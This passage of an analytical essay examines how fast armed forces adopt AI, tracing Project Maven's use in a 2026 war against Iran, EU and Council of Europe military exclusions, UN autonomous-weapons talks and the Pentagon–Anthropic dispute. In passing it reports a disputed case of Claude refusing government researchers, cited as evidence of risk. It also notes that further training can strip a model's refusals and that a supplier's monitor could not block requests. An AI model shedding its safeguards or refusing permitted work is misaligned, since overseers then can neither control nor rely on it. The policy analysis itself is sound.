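All five are at least partly true of the United States, where the public evidence is best. But people who make the argument often use "adoption" for four different things. They may mean that a system can do a task in a test or demonstration (technical capability), that an armed force has a contract for it (purchase), that units have it for real operations (fielding), or that those units would struggle to work without it (reliance). An army can buy software that it never gives to units, or give them software that their officers ignore.

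### Project Maven

Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, has gone through all four stages. It began in April 2017, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work set up a team to apply machine learning to drone video, which analysts had been searching frame by frame. Google was the original AI contractor. In 2018 more than 3,000 of its employees signed a protest letter, and the company did not renew the contract, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026).

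*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the project moved from analysing video to choosing targets. Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, partnered with the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice. They developed the Maven Smart System with at least 21 companies. It combines data from satellites and other sensors, uses image recognition to mark possible targets, and sends a proposed strike through the chain of command for approval. Soldiers and developers revised the system in 90-day cycles and tested it in the Scarlet Dragon exercises.

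The armed forces used Maven in operations long before it had a secure budget. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) mentions its use in the 2021 airlift from Kabul and in supplying target coordinates to Ukraine in 2022. In August 2024 the Maven Smart System still had no guaranteed long-term funding. In March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", with stable funding of its own, by the end of September, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax.

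In 2024 the Pentagon gave the data company Palantir a Maven contract worth up to $480 million, and in May 2025 it raised the limit to $1.3 billion. That is the most the Pentagon may spend under the contract, not what it has spent. The headline in Tom's Hardware puts the investment at $13 billion, but the article itself gives the $1.3 billion limit and mentions a separate $10 billion Army agreement with Palantir.

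### Twenty people and two thousand

The most quoted figure about Maven comes from Probasco, who reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Targeting cells find targets and prepare strikes on them, and many people consider the Iraq cell the most efficient in American military history.

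This is good evidence of technical capability but weaker evidence of what Maven can do in a war. The corps developed the system largely through exercises, while the older cell had to find real targets with the equipment of its time. Probasco left out operational details because the system is in use, so outsiders can't check how similar the two tasks were. Kahn and colleagues cite her for the claim that Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100, but she compared staff numbers, not time.

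Army leaders hoped that Maven would let units make 1,000 good decisions about targets in an hour. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, or 36 seconds if two people had to check each target. By March 2026 the head of the agency that then ran Maven said the system could generate 1,000 recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware. That is different from making 1,000 good decisions, because software can produce recommendations much faster than officers can judge them.

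### The war against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. With Maven's help, they hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report, says that during preparations for the attack, Maven proposed hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. By then, Maven included Anthropic's language model Claude.

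Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, later said that Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports this and another official's claim that the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September. These figures are strong evidence that the military has fielded Maven but weaker evidence that it relies on it, because a user may rarely open the program. In March, Tom's Hardware reported only "more than 20,000 active users".

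There are better signs that the armed forces have come to rely on Maven. It has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), so some units may no longer have an alternative. Hours before the war began, Donald Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but the armed forces kept using Claude until they could replace it.

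Faster targeting did not bring a quick victory. By July the American commander in the region had reported that his target list was mostly exhausted, but in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. The total of 13,000 strikes does not measure Maven's contribution, because nobody knows how many the United States could have carried out without the software.

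More strikes can also mean more mistakes, even if AI doesn't make any individual decision worse. Suppose one target in 100 is wrong. A staff that selects 30 targets a day would make about two mistakes a week, while one that selects 340 would make about 24. Investigators would have far more cases to examine, and the staff might repeat an error many times before anyone found its cause.

On the first day of the war, a strike on a girls' school in the city of Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Press reports cited by O'Connor attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but don't establish how much each contributed. Almost nine months later, the Pentagon had not published its findings. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, thinks checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine makes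 the decision. By that standard, the United States' public review of its mistakes lagged far behind its use of AI.

### Fear of falling behind

A state that believes it leads in military AI can still fear falling behind. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He wrote that the United States must build on its lead over its adversaries, but also that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A larger American lead might therefore do little to slow the race.

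Some people who warn about the military AI race also benefit from it. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, divides the world into countries that have such capabilities and countries that don't, and his company sells them. Officials seeking larger budgets also have a motive to raise the alarm. These warnings may still be sincere, but they are not independent evidence of how fast rivals are moving.

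There is much less public evidence on China and Russia. Kahn and colleagues write that both, like the United States, are experimenting with decision-support systems in their command structures, but that most military systems of this kind are still in research and development. The evidence is better for countries that have recently been at war. Ukraine uses Delta and similar systems to combine battlefield data and recommend actions, and Israel has used Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets in Gaza. The argument that military adoption may outpace regulation is therefore best supported for a few armed forces and certain tasks.

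### Orders from the top, money from Congress

Robert Work started Project Maven with a memo, and Steve Feinberg made it permanent with another. Pete Hegseth's strategy went further by creating a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He listed testing, certification and contracting among the "blockers" that officials should eliminate. He also ordered that a system's future funding depend mainly on how much it is used and how it affects missions, which gives managers a reason to increase its use.

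Congress can still slow adoption because it controls funding and writes the statutes that the board cannot waive. In 2022 an official said that Congress had held up Maven's transfer to a new Pentagon office (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*). In September 2026 the Pentagon was still asking Congress to pay for government-owned data centres. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* contrasts Hegseth's demand for speed with binding requirements in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026.

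Reorganisation takes time even when the defence secretary wants it. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, and two months later officials were still setting deadlines to firm up the plan (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). An order can quickly spread existing software, but it is much less effective at producing data centres or a new command.

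### Commercial models

In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That December it launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial models to its three million civilian and military personnel, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes plans to put xAI's model Grok on classified and unclassified networks.

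Hegseth's strategy requires the newest models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release. It also requires new contracts to permit "any lawful use", so that suppliers cannot impose restrictions beyond those in law. The 30-day rule makes sense for drafting letters or summarising documents, because soldiers and civilians use models for these tasks in much the same way.

For targeting, 30 days is a third of one Maven development cycle. Suppose a company releases a new model every 60 days and thorough military testing takes 90. Under the 30-day rule, the armed forces would always be using a model that had not been fully tested, because they would start using each one 60 days before its testing ends and replace it on the day testing ends.

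Commercial models are still less suited to nuclear warning. In the Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, Michael Horowitz explains that a chatbot trained on internet data will not detect a Russian missile launch any faster. That task needs specially collected data. If those data are classified, the Pentagon cannot train a model on them in commercial data centres. Officials told Harper's conference audience that secure computing power was one of their biggest shortages.

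### What outsiders can see

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how American forces choose targets, without telling the public. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the new doctrine describes a future change from systems in which a person initiates each action to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". Both statements can be accurate, since the official was describing current practice. But the latest edition available to the public dates from 2018, so voters and most researchers cannot compare the new doctrine with the official's statement.

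Secrecy has not prevented all scrutiny. Journalists obtained the doctrine and Feinberg's letter, and officials with access to secret material can examine the programmes. In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general reviewed the Maven team's contracts and found that the team had managed them well but should document its methods better. The review did not assess how often the software was wrong.

Secrecy also slows adoption, because companies need clearances and secure computers before they can work with classified data. Once a system is in use, most of these requirements have been met, but secrecy still hinders outside scrutiny.

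### The European timetable

The European Union's AI Act is the most prominent example of slow civilian regulation. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its first bans took effect in February 2025. The duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. An amending law postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

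| Step | Project Maven | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start | April 2017: memo creates the team | April 2021: Commission proposes the law |
| Early effect | 2021: use in the Kabul airlift | February 2025: first bans apply |
| Late step | September 2026: deadline to become a program of record | December 2027 and August 2028: high-risk duties apply |
| Time from start to late step | About 9.4 years | About 6.6 and 7.3 years |

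By these dates, Maven took longer than the law, but soldiers could use and improve it throughout those nine years, while a legal duty binds no one until it takes effect. A government can also postpone a law quickly. The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, and it took effect eight months later.

The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military purposes, so its delays did not leave Maven unregulated. American officers would have faced the same rules in the Iran war even if every duty had applied on time. The fifth premise is therefore true but does little to support the conclusion. Military adoption may outpace regulation, but only military rules are relevant to that comparison.

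### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon had rules on autonomy in weapons more than eight years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), a directive issued in November 2012, requires senior officials to review certain weapons before development and again before fielding. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023 as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), with guidelines meant to make failures less likely and less harmful.

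The directive is strong evidence against the claim that military rules always come after civilian ones, but weaker evidence that the rules restrain anyone. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had been required to undergo the senior review, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Either no proposed weapon had the combination of autonomy and lethality that triggers the review, or officials had granted waivers, which the directive allows for "urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised version for keeping such waivers and leaving key terms ambiguous.

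The review is also poorly suited to software that selects targets. A drone that finds and attacks a vehicle by itself would probably trigger a review. Maven probably would not, because an officer approves each strike, even if that officer has only 72 seconds and no other source of information. Yet Maven may involve little more human judgement than the drone does.

The Pentagon can revise its own directive much faster than Congress or the EU can pass a law, but it can relax the directive just as easily. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg story. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the Pentagon should update its definitions instead of starting again.

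### Why armed forces are often slow

Hegseth created a board to remove barriers, which suggests that the Pentagon was not adopting AI quickly. Ten months later, he issued new guidance to reform the "historically lengthy approval processes" for weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Drones were an obvious and urgent threat by then, so the delay was not due to a lack of motive.

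Soldiers also have reason to reject bad software, because they may die if it fails. Some members of the 18th Airborne Corps at first doubted that AI could help artillery. Later, when they noticed that an algorithm had become less accurate, they switched it off. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, said in 2023 that "unsafe systems are ineffective systems", according to an article from Joint Base San Antonio. This interest in reliability gives some protection even without a law, but it protects soldiers better than foreign civilians. A unit quickly notices when software misses enemy tanks, but may never learn that the software has marked a school as a barracks.

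Nuclear command changes slowly partly because developers get little feedback on its software. A targeting staff that handles hundreds of targets a day soon finds some of its software's faults, and developers can correct them in the next version. But developers of nuclear warning software have no real attacks to learn from. The United States is replacing much of its nuclear command system, but the work will continue into the 2030s.

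### Which functions move quickly

| Function | Furthest stage with good public evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis, planning and target lists | Reliance | Time for people to check the results |
| Office work | Fielding | Access to secure networks |
| Logistics in a long war | Partial fielding | Poorly connected data |
| Weapons that choose their own targets | Capability and purchase, with some fielding | Testing, reliability and review |
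| Nuclear launch decisions | None in the United States | Policy, rare data and the cost of error |

These judgements apply to the United States and are broad, since a single function can include both old and new software. Stanley said the Pentagon was "really good" at targeting but not at tracing supplies back through the companies that make them. Most of the fast-moving functions handle information, so the armed forces can update them without building new equipment.

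Horowitz considers the use of AI in conventional surveillance inevitable. A government could therefore keep AI out of its launch systems for decades while using AI surveillance that changes, every few months, the intelligence its leaders see.

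## Why civilian AI rules leave out military uses

Lawmakers deliberately excluded surveillance and targeting software from most AI laws. The exclusions vary in scope, and some are much better justified than others.

### What the exclusions say

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion depends on the system's purpose rather than its user, so it also covers a targeting system that a private contractor runs for an army. Some uses are hard to classify. For example, a defence ministry that uses AI to sort applicants for cleaning jobs is supporting national defence but also making an ordinary hiring decision.

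Recital 24 of the EU AI Act, an explanatory paragraph (artificialintelligenceact.eu), covers AI systems with both military and civilian uses. A company that markets a system for both purposes must comply with the Act, but the Act doesn't cover an army's use of the system. If someone uses a military system for a non-military purpose, even temporarily, the Act applies and the user must make sure the system complies. The Act doesn't cover a civilian system while an army is using it for military purposes.

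An earlier draft of the Act was less clear about what the military exclusion covered. ECNL (2022), a European civil-liberties group, asked whether it would include weapons software that a company developed without a government order, and whether it would include peacekeeping. The exclusion in the final text does cover such software, because it applies regardless of who carries out the activity. Whether it covers peacekeeping is still arguable, since the recital lists humanitarian purposes among those that bring a system back under the Act.

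The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its own AI convention for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3, governments need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, but those activities must still respect human-rights law and democratic institutions (Council of Europe, 2024). Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises this as a "blanket exemption". The convention excludes national defence altogether, with no such condition, because the organisation's founding statute excludes defence from its work (European Commission, 2025). Other human-rights treaties may still apply to what an army does.

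The United States has no general federal AI law, and recent state laws barely address military use. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers of the largest models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but its definition of those risks excludes lawful activity by the federal government. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also places its duties on developers. States could not tell federal forces how to fight anyway. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary, and its main terms cover the companies' internal controls and outside auditors, not what armed forces may do with their models.

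### Three hard cases

Suppose a company sells the same image-recognition model to a hospital for reading scans and to a military targeting cell for reading satellite images. Once the Act's high-risk duties apply, the company will have to test and document the hospital product and report serious incidents. If the hospital finds that the model is overconfident about blurred images, the company must tell the authorities, but the Act doesn't require it to warn the targeting cell. If the targeting cell finds the fault first, secrecy may prevent it from telling the company, and the hospital will keep using a faulty product. The company could also package the model as two products, in which case the Act would cover only the hospital's.

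Suppose an army lends its drone-surveillance software to the police for a weekend to look for a suspect at a football match. The recital makes the police responsible for compliance, but they may be unable to comply because the army's supplier never had to write the documents the Act requires. If the suspect may be planning a terrorist attack, the government could call the search a matter of national security and claim the exclusion. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, published by Verfassungsblog, warns that national security and public security are hard to separate in practice. Whether the Act applies could therefore depend on how officials describe the threat.

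The developer of a general-purpose model has duties under the Act for the base model because it sells that model to the public. The Act doesn't apply to an army that trains the model further on classified data, such as intercepted messages, for military use only. Further training can weaken a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and the developer can't repeat its safety tests because it isn't allowed to see the new data or the results. Its published assessment would then cover only the base model, which the army no longer uses.

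### How good the reasons are

The EU has a sound legal reason for excluding military uses from its AI Act, because Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security as the sole responsibility of each member state. But France or Poland could pass a law on its own army's software, and the US Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces. The EU can also attach conditions to its funding. For example, its European Defence Fund may not pay for lethal autonomous weapons that strike people without the possibility of meaningful human control. Limited legal power therefore explains the AI Act's exclusion, but not why national parliaments have done so little to regulate military AI themselves.

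The EU AI Act's exclusion of military and national security uses may be wider than the EU's courts would accept. *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that it conflicts with earlier case law. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that a government ordering telecoms companies to keep customers' data could not escape EU law merely by invoking national security. A later ruling could narrow the exclusion on similar grounds, though this is more likely for intelligence work by private companies than for weapons.

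Secrecy is a weaker reason to leave out military uses. A public register of targeting systems would help an enemy, but the AI Act already deals with a similar problem by putting police and border systems in a non-public part of its database. American law on federal advisory committees also covers the Pentagon and exempts only certain material. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports on a lawsuit under that law against Project Meridian, a panel that advises the Pentagon on future military technology. In November a judge ordered the Pentagon to preserve the panel's records, but she has not yet ruled on whether it broke the law. Secrecy is a good reason to let only inspectors with security clearances see military software, but not to go without inspectors.

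Recital 24 also calls public international law the more appropriate framework for the use of lethal force. This is partly right, because product-safety law tries to stop products from injuring people, whereas soldiers may lawfully kill enemy soldiers. The law of armed conflict governs whom they may attack and how. They must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains.

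But that law mainly governs the conduct of attacks, and it sets few detailed standards for software. Suppose an update makes a program mistake buses for military trucks three times in 100 instead of once. A commander who knew this and attacked without checking might break the law. But the law doesn't specify how often someone must measure the error rate, or require the supplier to tell the commander of changes to it. It has even fewer rules for software that gives a president a false warning in peacetime, because a warning is not an attack.

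Separate institutions also help to explain the gap. Telecommunications ministers handled the AI Act in the EU's Council, while disarmament diplomats negotiate on weapons. The UN General Assembly limited its first broad resolution on AI, adopted in March 2024, to the non-military domain. This made agreement easier, since a government could support safe civilian AI without revealing what weapons it wanted. But governments can choose to cover both military and civilian uses in one treaty, as they did with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and provides for inspections of civilian chemical plants.

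The best reason for caution about regulating military AI is that it requires agreement among states. The EU can regulate foreign companies by itself because they want to sell in its market, but it has no similar leverage over the Russian army. If a government bans a useful weapon and its rivals don't, its own forces may be at a disadvantage. This argument is much weaker against rules on testing or reporting faults, because an army benefits from finding out that its software mistakes schools for barracks.

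### Why reports on AI risk do the same

Many policy reports also leave out military AI. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* explained that defence activities are especially sensitive, often involve classified information and need separate safeguards, such as the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. The mandate of the UN's scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025, covers only the non-military domain. The European Commission's 2020 white paper, which preceded the AI Act, excluded military uses in one sentence and gave no reason.

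Risk analysts also have less evidence about military AI. They can buy access to a commercial chatbot and test it thousands of times, but they can't do that with a classified targeting system. It is reasonable to leave out what they can't examine, but readers may mistake a list of civilian risks for a list of all the important ones, even though it omits some of the most lethal uses of AI.

### What governs military AI instead

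Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to review each new weapon they develop or buy and determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined but conducts legal reviews under its own policy. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. Reviewers have to decide when a software update has changed a weapon enough to require a new review, and whether a program that only recommends targets counts as a weapon.

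National directives, such as the Pentagon's on autonomous weapons, add requirements that a government can change on its own. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers much more than weapons. More than 50 states have endorsed it, agreeing that armed forces should test military AI throughout its life, train the people who use it and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The declaration isn't legally binding and has no inspectors, and China and Russia haven't endorsed it.

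Support for broader promises has fallen. In 2023, about 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. China did not endorse the more detailed document at the Seoul summit in 2024. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 states present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

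The instruments also differ in what they cover. The table shows how each applies to a weapon, a targeting program like Maven, and an intelligence summary that might influence a nuclear decision. Its judgements are interpretations, since governments dispute some of the boundaries.

| Instrument | Weapon that selects its own targets | Target list that an officer approves | Intelligence summary for a president |
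|---|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Yes | Yes, when someone attacks a target on it | Rarely |
| Article 36 weapons review | Yes | Disputed | Probably not |
| 2023 Political Declaration | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proposed UN rules on autonomous weapons | Yes | No | No |

Only the non-binding declaration clearly covers all three, so the rules are weakest for the software most likely to mislead leaders in a nuclear crisis.

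### The talks on autonomous weapons

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. According to Anews, the user of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Existing law applies to these weapons, but a new protocol could add specific bans, for example on weapons that target people, so that states would not have to argue over each design under general rules.

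In October 2026, 163 states in a General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Government experts had agreed on possible elements of such an instrument, but not on whether it should be binding. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries then proposed that the convention's review conference in November open negotiations. About 100 states favoured binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

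The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives the experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains that the main obstacle is the consensus rule, which lets any one of the convention's 128 parties block a decision.

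The mandate is a modest advance, because the experts are now supposed to produce an instrument, not just discuss one. But it does nothing to overcome the objections of the states that matter most. Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as the states that banned anti-personnel landmines did in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might still discourage their use, but at first it would mainly bind countries that already wanted the rules.

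### When a supplier sets the limits

A supplier can try to set limits by contract where the law sets none. The best test of this so far is the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. American defence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not technically enforce these terms or see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. A monitoring tool scored requests for risk, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the tool couldn't block the requests.

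In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses", a condition that Hegseth's strategy later extended to every AI contract. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. Hegseth told the company in February 2026 that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. He gave it three days to agree and said that if it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries, or might use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later observed that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger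 to national security and as essential to it.

Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. The company challenged each designation in a different court. In August Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, though she said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that, on the majority's reading, it was enough that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, because the second law did not require the government to show bad intent.

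Some of the evidence for that risk was thin. The majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at a government agency. Lin's order describes what seems to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not the one for national-security users. The majority also relied on a more relevant piece of evidence, Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would violate its terms. But Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

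The dispute was still unresolved in late November 2026. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Until then, the designation that the court upheld is all the government needs. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors who rely on Anthropic's models still face legal risk.

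On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also said Anthropic's terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development. The prohibitions he described are much broader than the two restrictions that Lin's order describes as the final point of disagreement.

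### Whether contracts can replace law

A supplier knows better than a legislature how its model fails, and it can change its terms in weeks. But a buyer with several suppliers can switch to another if one refuses. If each of the four companies that signed Pentagon contracts in 2025 had an independent 70% chance of keeping a given restriction under pressure, the chance that all four would keep it would be about 24%. The real chance may be lower, because each company knows that a competitor will take the work.

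In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier of essential military software should not keep control over lawful uses of it. This view has a good democratic basis, since voters can remove a president but not the head of a company. However, it depends on the law already containing suitable limits. The most specific American limits on autonomous weapons are in the Pentagon's own directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite or waive. Under an "all lawful uses" contract, the Pentagon therefore decides much of what it may do with the software. Thayer's argument is a reason for Congress to set the limits.

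The appeals court's ruling may also make suppliers less cautious. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials told the court that companies would avoid safeguards if they could be excluded for any the Pentagon disliked. The ruling could reach far beyond Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one judge called Claude a "fundamental black box" at a hearing in May, but the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models.

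### Separate rules or shared ones

Supporters of separate regimes can point out that a civilian regulator knows little about air defence and may lack the security clearance to study it. Civilian and military rules also have different aims, because a medical device should never harm a patient while a missile is supposed to destroy its target. Combining the rules could weaken civilian protection. If the AI Act had covered armies, defence ministries would probably have demanded exceptions for urgent operations, and police forces might have asked for the same ones. Governments might also have rejected the whole law.

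The case for regulating civilian and military AI together is that armies and civilians increasingly use the same models from the same companies. A fault in a base model can affect both a hospital and a military targeting team, and separate rules make each less likely to learn from the other. Exclusions also give companies and officials a reason to label a partly civilian system as military or a matter of national security.

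These arguments apply to different parts of a system, so governments don't have to put the whole system under one set of rules. They could set common rules for base models, covering security, testing and the reporting of faults, and leave attacks and nuclear warning to military law. Cleared inspectors could check the versions that armed forces have trained further. Civilian users could easily warn armed forces about faults, but armed forces would find it harder to warn civilian users, because an enemy who learned that a program fails to recognise a certain kind of launcher would know which launcher to use.
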